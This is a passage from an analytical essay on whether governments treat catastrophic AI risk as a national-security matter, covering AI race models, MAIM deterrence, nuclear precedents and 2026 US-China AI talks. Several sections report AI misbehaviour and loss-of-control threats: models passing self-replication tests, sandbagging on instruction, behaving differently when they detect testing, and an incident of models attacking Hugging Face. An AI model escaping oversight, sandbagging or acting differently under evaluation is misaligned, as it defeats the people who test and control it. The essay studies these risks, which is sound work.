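How well this applies to AI depends on when the danger comes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow the longer a dangerous situation lasts, from transition risks, which pass once a change is complete. If the main danger from AI is a transition within the next few years, today's leaders may have to live through it, so they have less reason to leave it to their successors. If each new system adds a small chance of catastrophe, leaders could keep accepting one more system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds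 It, Everyone Dies*, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money until the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

### The state system and national identity

Some scholars look for causes deeper than any particular rivalry. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, the Russian scholars Uchaev and Kvartalnov begin by arguing that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that history will continue indefinitely. A warning that humanity could end contradicts this assumption, so anyone who gives it ends up challenging the state system itself. The result, they argue, is a "nudge" toward believing that humanity can live with the danger.

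Uchaev and Kvartalnov examine the climate debates of 1987 to 1992 as well as the atomic negotiations. The climate debates are more useful evidence against the rivalry thesis because the Cold War ended during them. If officials still reasoned as their predecessors had in the 1940s, hostility between Washington and Moscow cannot be the only cause of that reasoning.

Their explanation does not easily account for successful cooperation, however. Under the same state system, governments phased out CFCs rather than live with a growing hole in the ozone layer. The argument is more convincing if it applies only to remedies that would seriously limit what states can do. International control of atomic energy would have restricted their sovereignty much more than replacing a refrigerant did.

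Lewis-Jones asks why governments rely on nuclear deterrence when its failure could destroy them. He argues that survival cannot be their real motive and points instead to "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Familiar routines, even dangerous ones, help provide this. NATO, for example, describes itself as a nuclear alliance and says it will remain one as long as nuclear weapons exist. Disarmament would disturb that identity even if it made NATO's members physically safer.

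A simpler possible explanation is that governments believe deterrence is safer than disarming while others keep their weapons, and they could be right in the short run. The risk of nuclear war alone does not show that leaders value identity above survival. Lewis-Jones's case would be much stronger with evidence that leaders rejected a disarmament plan they believed to be safe.

His explanation is also closer to the rivalry thesis than it first appears. States partly define themselves against an enemy, as the United States did against the Soviet Union, so deterrence and hostility sustain each other. He proposes restoring relations among the great powers through "common security", an arrangement in which adversaries seek safety together rather than against one another.

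### What would happen to AI if rivalry eased

These explanations predict different outcomes if the United States and China no longer saw each other as enemies. The predictions below are inferences, since most of the explanations come from work on other technologies.

| Explanation | Relation to the rivalry thesis | Prediction for AI if rivalry eased |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Replaces it for climate change and supplements it for AI | Talks become easier, but companies and countries still try to profit from others' restraint, so an agreement needs monitoring and penalties. |
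| Uncertainty and uneven capacities | Supplements it | Rules stay vague while experts disagree about the danger, and countries without advanced AI still want access to it. |
| Lock-in | Supplements it by explaining why a danger can outlast the rivalry behind it | Governments may limit new systems but seldom give up the ones that their economies and armies depend on. |
| Neglect of rare disasters | Supplements it | Leaders postpone costly limits unless they expect a catastrophe during their own time in office. |
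| The state system | Would replace it, if correct | Governments keep treating AI as manageable and resist any strong international authority over it. |
| National identity | Overlaps with it | Resistance to limits fades slowly if leading in AI has become part of how a country sees itself. |

The end of the Cold War is the nearest thing to a test. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank by roughly half between the mid-1980s and 2000, which suggests that rivalry accounted for much of their size. But the nuclear powers kept thousands of warheads and still relied on deterrence. Rendall observes that the United States also rejected much less drastic reforms of the international order than disarmament would have required. This is consistent with rivalry building up a danger and other forces helping to preserve it. It does not show which of those forces mattered most, because lock-in, neglect, the state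 system and national identity could each explain why some weapons remained.

Sears could include several of these forces in his theory. Lock-in strengthens domestic groups with an interest in the technology, and the neglect of rare disasters affects leaders' beliefs about threats. But if those groups and beliefs would block action even without a rival, rivalry is one cause among several rather than the main one. That seems right for climate change, but rivalry probably matters more for AI because governments value the technology partly for its military uses.

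The timing of any improvement in relations would also matter. If the United States and China became less hostile while their economies and armed forces could still do without the most dangerous AI systems, they would mainly have to overcome uncertainty and free-riding. If relations improved after they had built their defenses around such systems, their problem would be closer to that of nuclear weapons in the 1990s, when better relations led to smaller arsenals but not to abolition.

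## Whether a national-security approach can take catastrophic AI risk seriously

Relations between the United States and China may improve too late, or not at all. But a government could still reduce the danger from AI out of self-interest, because human extinction would destroy its own nation too. If governments did this on a large enough scale, they would protect everyone while acting on the national narrative, and premise 4 of the rivalry thesis, that the national narrative's victory blocks adequate action, would be wrong.

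### The argument from national survival

Sears accepted the first step of this argument, that a threat to humankind is also a threat to national survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as writing that "there can be no states or nations without the continuation of humanity". He thought this was a problem for realists, because states that put their survival first should have dealt with such threats, and they mostly have not.

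Security agencies have large budgets, legal authority and experience of planning for unlikely disasters, and they know things that companies do not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is secret, so governments have to help test whether an AI system could help someone build one. In 2025 the US agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal helped Anthropic develop a filter that recognizes dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

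A national appeal may also win political support more easily. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, opposes the race with China but concedes that competition with China is essentially the only message that still persuades both American parties to support large public spending.

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless argue that a nation will not necessarily act to prevent extinction, even though extinction would destroy it. In their example, the United States could build superintelligence now and believes it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If American leaders consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build superintelligence because doing so halves the chance of disaster.

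The result depends heavily on treating defeat as no better than extinction. Suppose extinction is *k* times as bad as Chinese dominance, and China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. The expected harm from building superintelligence is then 0.1*k*. The expected harm from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1*k* + 0.9), or 0.02*k* + 0.18. The two are equal when *k* is 2.25, so a government that considered extinction three times as bad as defeat would hold back.

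Governments have not always put survival ahead of defeating a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials in an AI race could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project set the tolerable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

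National self-interest can justify great caution, but only if leaders believe that the danger is real and that extinction would be much worse than losing to a rival.

### Three dangers that call for different policies

Officials who call AI a national-security issue could be worried about any of three dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues treat separately: rival states, "rogue actors" such as terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. Policies that reduce one danger can increase another.

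| Danger | Policies it favors | Likely effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's AI | Faster development, limits on chip exports, secrecy, sabotage | Speed and secrecy raise the risk at home. Sabotage may delay the rival's most dangerous work. |
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Guarding model files, tracking chips, checking customers, training models to refuse dangerous requests | These measures help somewhat, because fewer people can obtain a powerful system and remove its safeguards. |
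| Loss of control over one's own AI | Testing, monitoring, isolation from outside networks, slower development or a pause | These measures reduce the risk directly, but they also slow the country down. |

Misuse of AI fits most easily into existing security policy. It has a human culprit, and governments already restrict uranium, nerve-agent ingredients and dangerous pathogens. Great powers also gain little from letting terrorists have any of these.

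Loss of control fits less well. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways it could happen. Armies and businesses could come to depend on AI so completely that nobody could switch it off, somebody could deliberately release a system without safeguards, or automated AI research could move too fast for people to supervise. To illustrate the third, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

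Human reviewers could not keep up at that speed, so a government that insisted on thorough review would have to slow the work down. A government that mainly fears a rival's AI will be reluctant to do that.

### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to get far enough ahead that they can slow down. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the greatest risks come from a close race, in which both sides would abandon caution. A "healthy lead" would give the democracies a margin of error. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that they might spend six extra months making the AI safe.

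Whether a country can pause and stay ahead depends largely on the size of its lead. If its rival keeps the same pace and steals nothing, a country that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be six months ahead, but a country that is two months ahead would end up four months behind. Aschenbrenner also has to assume that six months would be enough to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, so his plan will not reassure people who expect that to take many years.

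Futerman's objection that officials who had won a lead by treating AI as a matter of survival would not then relax is about how governments behave. He and Corin Katzke make another objection, which accepts Aschenbrenner's assumptions and tries to show that racing would still be dangerous. If superintelligence would overpower every army on earth, losing control of it would be as bad as the worst military defeat. An AI could gain such an advantage only by improving very quickly, since rivals could match slow progress, and quick improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control.

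The same assumptions would give China the motive for a first strike that Futerman described in his essay. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult with such large data centers. Or China might expect to win, which would require a race so close that the United States had no safety margin.

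Werner adds that China might try to stop everyone by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

The final danger Katzke and Futerman describe is domestic. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies could probably also use it to defeat the opposition at home, so an American victory might not preserve the democracy it was meant to protect.

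This argument is effective against racing for a decisive advantage. It is weaker for a government that expects AI to bring gradual economic and military gains. Katzke and Futerman say such a government can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a national project to dominate the world would provoke an attack. They also reject leaving companies unregulated and adopting a voluntary moratorium, the latter because armies want many of the capabilities it would forbid. They instead propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

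Under MAIM, a state that made a reckless bid for superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. They could start with espionage and move on to corrupting the training process, attacking the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be hard to prevent. Putting a large data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and an insider could still sabotage it. They recommend placing data centers far from cities and agreeing in advance on which projects are acceptable.

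If this worked, it would be a serious counterexample to premise 4. Governments acting only for themselves could still delay the most dangerous AI research. A rival's loss of control over its AI would become a reason to intervene, so national security would cover the danger to humanity as well as the danger of conquest.

However, states would have to recognize a dangerous project in time, and automated AI research may look much like ordinary commercial work from the outside. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium partly because states could not verify it, yet MAIM also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. They reply that spies could supply some of this knowledge and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

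A government might also mistakenly blame a rival for an accidental failure and retaliate, or attack a harmless project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites several commentators, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued that the proposal would not meet the conditions for deterrence without changes. Even the proposal's inventors do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

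### When self-interest favors restraint

Katzke and Futerman think that informed governments would prefer an agreement to either a race or a standoff. They model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. The table shows what one country gains in each case.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
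| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table reverses the 2 and the 0. That would make restraint the better choice whatever the other country did, which contradicts the text, so the reversal is probably a misprint.

If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better once *p* exceeds one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore believe that an agreement could survive with far from perfect verification. But suppose a country expected 9 rather than 2 from racing alone, because it thought it could control superintelligence and dominate its rival. Restraint would then be better only if the country was more than 50 percent confident that its rival was holding back.

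*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines those payoffs. It models a leading country and a trailing one, each of which either pauses or races, and assumes racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The other inputs are the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain it is whether anyone can build superintelligence. Four situations can result.

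| Situation | Leading country | Trailing country |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe Harmony" | Pauses | Pauses |
| "Trust" | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to |
| "Subversion" | Pauses | Races to catch up |
| "Preemption" | Races | Races |

In the model, countries are most likely to race when they are almost level, because cutting corners could then decide the winner. A pause becomes more attractive when winning matters less, when catastrophe looks worse, or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. The "Subversion" case poses a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that the leader will use its lead for caution. The leader has good reason to do so, but its pause gives the rival a reason to speed up.

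Roussel and colleagues admit that the conditions for a moratorium now look narrow, though they think fear of AI is widening them. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. Most of their evidence comes from scientists and the public, but their model depends on what governments believe. In September 2026 President Trump still described AI as a contest that somebody would win.

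Both papers nevertheless weaken the rivalry thesis in one respect, by showing that two governments could put their own nations first and still agree to stop if they feared losing control enough and trusted each other a little.

### Narrowing what counts as a security matter

A government could reserve emergency security measures for a few AI activities, such as publishing a model that can design viruses, connecting AI to nuclear command, or letting AI research run without human supervision. Medical and commercial systems would stay under ordinary rules.

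Governments distinguish long-range nuclear weapons meant to destroy a country from smaller ones meant for the battlefield, and have negotiated over them separately. A similar distinction for AI would make it easier to tell a rival which projects are alarming. It would also direct attention to what a system can do rather than who built it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, for instance, American commentators mostly discussed China's progress, even though anyone could download and modify the model.

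General-purpose AI is difficult to divide into separate kinds, because the same model may write commercial software, find weaknesses in a power grid and help to design its successor. An agency with emergency powers over one kind of AI may also find reasons to extend them to others.

### Helping a rival keep its weapons safe

If self-interest can make a state care about dangers inside a rival's program, some states should have helped their rivals to be safer. This has happened with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a bomb without a code. American officials described the idea openly, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. A rogue Soviet officer who fired a weapon would have endangered Americans too.

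Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when the United States gave other nuclear powers this kind of help and when it refused. He found that the technology mattered as well as the politics. An official could explain the principle of a lock in a speech, but more complicated safety systems required specialists to work together, and they had to know and trust one another already to do so without revealing too much. In the 1990s, Chinese experts showed interest in the locks, but the United States declined to share them.

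Hendrycks and colleagues cite a larger program, in which the United States paid to secure and dismantle the Soviet Union's weapons after it collapsed, under a 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. They attribute this to "self-preservation" rather than altruism. But the program is weaker evidence about how rivals behave, because Russia was then poor and friendly, and the cooperation mostly ended by 2014 as relations deteriorated. Permissive action links are better evidence, since the two countries were close to war in 1962.

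Rivalry has interrupted such work with China as well. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint center near Beijing for nuclear security training. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement". Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026, so the professional contacts that Ding considers important have continued.

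RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that the United States may want, for its own protection, to make Chinese AI systems safer, but must avoid making them more capable. It suggests that sharing methods of managing risk and reporting accidents would be safer than sharing technical research.

That caution is justified. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, do not make the weapons more powerful, whereas a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly for safety, and it helped turn AI models into popular products. The locks also did not require either superpower to give up a weapon. The Nunn–Lugar program did dismantle weapons, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The nuclear cases support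 the view that rivals can cooperate against accidents and theft, but they are little evidence of whether a rival would stop building something it wanted.

### What governments have tested

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, with instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks" in much the same areas.

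The British institute kept working on loss of control. In July 2025 it announced a fund of £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human direction. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covered both kinds of danger:

- **Misuse:** The best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although some took much longer to defeat than others.
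- **Loss of control:** Success on simplified tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Models could deliberately perform badly on a test when testers told them to, but the institute had not seen them do so spontaneously.

The tests for loss of control mostly measured whether a model could escape supervision. Finding out whether a model would try is much harder, because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently during one. A government that treats only demonstrated dangers as real could therefore discover a loss of control too late.

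American policy has paid more attention to rivals and misuse. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race for global dominance. It also ordered research on understanding and controlling AI systems, largely because armed forces cannot rely on weapons that behave unpredictably. In September 2025 the American center reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. The finding is useful information about misuse, but it also served as a warning against buying from a competitor.

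The administration restricted several American models in 2026, which shows it was willing to slow the country's own companies, at least briefly, when it saw a danger. But the September accord left compliance to the companies.

Security analysts can study loss of control with their usual methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Normally the threat is a person or state that exploits a vulnerability. With highly autonomous AI, the report explains, a vulnerability in supervision can create the threat. It recommends that governments build enough expertise to evaluate AI systems without relying on companies' assurances. It also considers whether evidence of a danger will arrive in time to act on it, which is a better standard for loss of control than waiting for a demonstration.

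### Secrecy and the people who worry about safety

Futerman would expect these institutions to become less cautious as AI becomes more important to national power, and to push aside their safety experts, just as the security establishment once pushed aside the atomic scientists. He also thinks secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to object.

The British institute is some evidence against him. It has the word "security" in its name, employs researchers who worry about loss of control, and publishes many of its results. However, it tests other people's models rather than building its own. His warning applies more strongly to the kind of secret national project that Aschenbrenner expects, because its managers would have a deadline and the power to classify bad news.

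A reader who commented on Futerman's essay in 2024 thought political opposition to AI safety was so strong that advocates should, as a compromise, approach national-security officials, whom Republicans might trust. The reader also expected this outreach to lead "more or less inevitably" to a Manhattan Project for AI. Futerman replied that the poor record of national securitization was a reason to look for other arguments Republicans would accept. He added that governments could protect model files and improve cybersecurity through ordinary politics.

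He also argued that if advanced AI was so expensive that only a government could pay for it, declaring it vital to national security would bring it closer, while doing nothing would be an easy way to pause it. This argument is weaker now. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2025 that some of the world's richest companies were already financing efforts to build superintelligence. Keeping security agencies out would no longer prevent a race, though bringing them in could still make it faster and more secret.

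### What a country can do alone

National self-interest works best where a country gets most of the benefit of its own precautions.

| Danger | What a country can do alone | What it needs from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals misuse AI | Secure its models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, repair weak computer systems | They must not publish equally dangerous models or let their own leak. |
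| It loses control of its own AI | Test, monitor, isolate or stop the system | Nothing in principle, but fear of falling behind makes stopping harder. |
| A rival loses control of its AI | Share safety methods and reports of accidents, or threaten sabotage | The rival must take precautions or stop. |
| A rival uses AI to dominate it | Strengthen its defenses and its ability to retaliate | Reliable limits on the most dangerous projects would help. |
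| The race leads to war | Avoid provocative projects and communicate clearly | The rival must do the same. |

Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and either loss would kill everyone. The combined risk is 19 percent. If the United States stops development, the risk falls to 10 percent, which is a large improvement for Americans and everyone else. But the remaining 10 percent is still far too high, and only China can remove it.

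China's risk might also change in response. With no close competitor, China could take more time over safety. Or it could see a chance to overtake the United States and spend less time on it, as the trailing country does in Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion" case.

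## What the United States–China talks on AI show

An American government considering a pause would want to know how China would respond. In 2026 the two governments began official talks on AI that could eventually help answer such questions. The talks are a useful test of the rivalry thesis because they began more than three years after Sears died, so he could not have fitted his theory to them. They are also hard for the thesis to explain, because two rivals agreed to discuss the dangers of the technology over which they compete most openly.

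### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two years earlier, the Biden administration sent technical experts to unsuccessful talks in Geneva, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

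People on both sides saw the new talks partly as a way to gain an advantage. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead.

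The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, just before the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo. The two governments agreed to:

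- establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI";
- hold the next exchange in November;
- open a communication channel for AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House's description of the same agreement beside the Chinese version. The wording is almost the same. The main difference is that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

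Neither description mentions inspections, penalties or a limit on AI development. The White House also did not explain what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Nothing published about the channel indicates whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a case like the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face.

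Some Chinese commentators wanted the November exchange to settle such details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the two sides first define "major risk" and serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one.

### What happened in November

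In a speech on November 10, US treasury secretary Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

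Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent announced what he considered a major achievement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The official Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military agreement.

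| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Timing of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Human control | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military operations. | Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. |
| Rules for other countries | The United States rejects global governance of AI. | China wants to discuss rules and standards that apply globally. |

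Governments often leave things out of their summaries, so the difference over human control does not mean that Bessent invented the agreement. But the understanding would be hard to enforce without a shared text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Both governments would also give up little by following it, because neither wants a machine to start a war without its permission. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

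It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI in November, and either government could count that as the exchange. But neither Bessent's comments afterward nor the Chinese report mentions a separate session of the dialogue, a definition of an incident or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met without announcing it. The only new result that either government made public was the understanding on military AI, which only the American side described.

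The two countries disagree more openly about global rules. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for "globally applicable rules and standards". Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

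### Chips and copied models

The rivalry continued throughout the talks. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centers. China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under license, though AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying it had ordered few while trying to develop its own chips. In the same interview, Bessent described AI as a common danger and called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

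The other main dispute is about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that on September 8, two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

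Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reported that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. If the American official was right, a lead over China may be too short to allow much safety work, because Chinese developers can use each new American model to train their own.

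The dispute also shows how a commercial matter can become a national security issue. A company that breaks OpenAI's terms of service would normally face a closed account or a lawsuit. In this case, intelligence agencies issued a public warning about firms from a rival country. The warning may have been justified, but it gave both governments another reason to treat exchanging technical information as dangerous.

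### The warning in Qiushi

In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, used language much closer to a humanity narrative. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

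The essay is evidence that people inside the Chinese system can describe AI as a danger to everyone without contradicting the party. It is weaker evidence of what Xi believes, since an essay in a party journal is not a decision by the leadership. China also has a strategic reason to promote this view. A country that is behind gains more from rules that slow everyone down than the country in the lead does, much as Stalin could gain from proposing to ban a weapon that only the Americans had. If China accepted limits on its own companies, that would be better evidence of sincerity than its support for rules in general.

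### What the competing explanations predict

The predictions below are inferences from the theories, and nobody made them in advance about these talks.

| Explanation | Prediction for the talks | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry prevents restraint | Leaders discuss common dangers but refuse limits that might help the other country. | Fits. Trump wanted to preserve the American lead. |
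| States avoid limits that are costly or hard to verify | Cheap measures such as alerts come first, and limits wait for safer inspections. | Fits. Neither government announced any inspections. |
| Uncertainty and weak institutions produce weak rules | Governments make vague promises and disagree about definitions. | Fits. "Incident" remained undefined. |
| National self-interest favors some safety measures | Rivals cooperate against accidents and misuse, and share some testing methods. | Fits in part. They agreed on a channel, but neither reported sharing any methods. |
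| The humanity narrative prevails | Both governments put the common danger first and accept costly limits. | Does not fit. |

The outcome of the talks counts against the last explanation but does little to distinguish among the other four. The reasons officials gave are more informative. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This directly supports the rivalry thesis, since he connected his reluctance to competition.

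But Trump had other reasons too. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A leader who doubts the danger might refuse limits even if he had no rival. Truman's doubts about the atomic bomb may likewise have mattered apart from his fear of Stalin. The American objection to global governance is also broader than the dispute with China. Stan reports that Washington asked the G20, which includes many of its allies, not to govern AI. Rivalry with China does not easily explain why the United States would refuse to make rules with Japan or Germany, although American officials may worry that any rule would slow their companies and not China's.

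### Scoring acceptance, action and danger

The score on acceptance, the first part of the three-part measure, is no. Sears's great-power consensus requires both countries to accept the humanity narrative, and Trump publicly rejects it. Xi's position is harder to judge, because "human control" could mean anything from a soldier supervising a drone to halting the development of superintelligence. The *Qiushi* essay moves China's score toward a partial yes, but historians would need private records to be confident.

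The talks do not meet Floyd's standard for extraordinary action either. Neither government announced new laws or emergency powers to deal with a threat from AI to humanity, and trade officials conducted the first session as part of ordinary diplomacy. The chip controls and the warning about distillation come closer, because they use the government's security powers on a fairly new problem. But the stated reason for them is China, so the strongest measures followed from the national narrative, as Sears would have expected.

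It is unclear whether the danger has fallen. Suppose an American AI system escaped its developers and damaged a Chinese power grid. China might mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. If the channel works, it should slightly lower the risk of war. But nothing the two governments have announced would stop either of them from building such a system, so the risk of losing control of AI is probably about the same as before. Domestic model testing may reduce that risk more, but it does not depend on the talks.

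For now, the talks belong in the row with no acceptance, no extraordinary action and no clear reduction in danger. This score is provisional, and Sears's score for AI should also have been provisional in 2022.

### Why dialogue is not restraint

The talks show that rivals can discuss a common danger, but Sears never claimed otherwise, and the 1946 negotiations over atomic energy had already shown it. Official talks still add to the unofficial ones among scientists, because only governments can promise to respond to an alert.

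Restraint is harder because it requires a government to give something up. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union opened that hotline in 1963, and by 1986 the Soviet nuclear stockpile had grown roughly tenfold. The hotline may have made a war by mistake less likely, but it did not slow the arms race.

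A closer precedent is the agreement on nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately if an accident or an unauthorized act might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems and to give notice of certain missile tests. The first SALT agreement followed eight months later. Governments can therefore agree on alerts and limits at about the same time, but the earlier agreement may not have led to SALT, since better satellites and the high cost of missile defenses also help explain it.

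The AI channel still lacks a published list of events like the one in 1971. It also creates a small version of the inspection trade-off, because a government that reports an escaped model reveals what the model can do and which safeguards failed. Former American officials saw the talks as a way to get a better view of Chinese weaknesses, which gives China a reason to report as little as possible.

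A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts thought modest steps could lead to deeper cooperation. They may be right, because governments must define a danger before they can limit it. But the same steps could replace limits if leaders cite them as evidence that they are already dealing with the problem.

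### What would count for or against the thesis

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations. Several developments would be informative:

- **A verified limit on development:** If both countries accepted a costly limit while they were still fighting over chips, it would be the strongest evidence against the thesis. If they justified it by the danger to humanity, it would also suggest that the humanity narrative had an effect. If they cited terrorism or accidents, national self-interest would be the better explanation.
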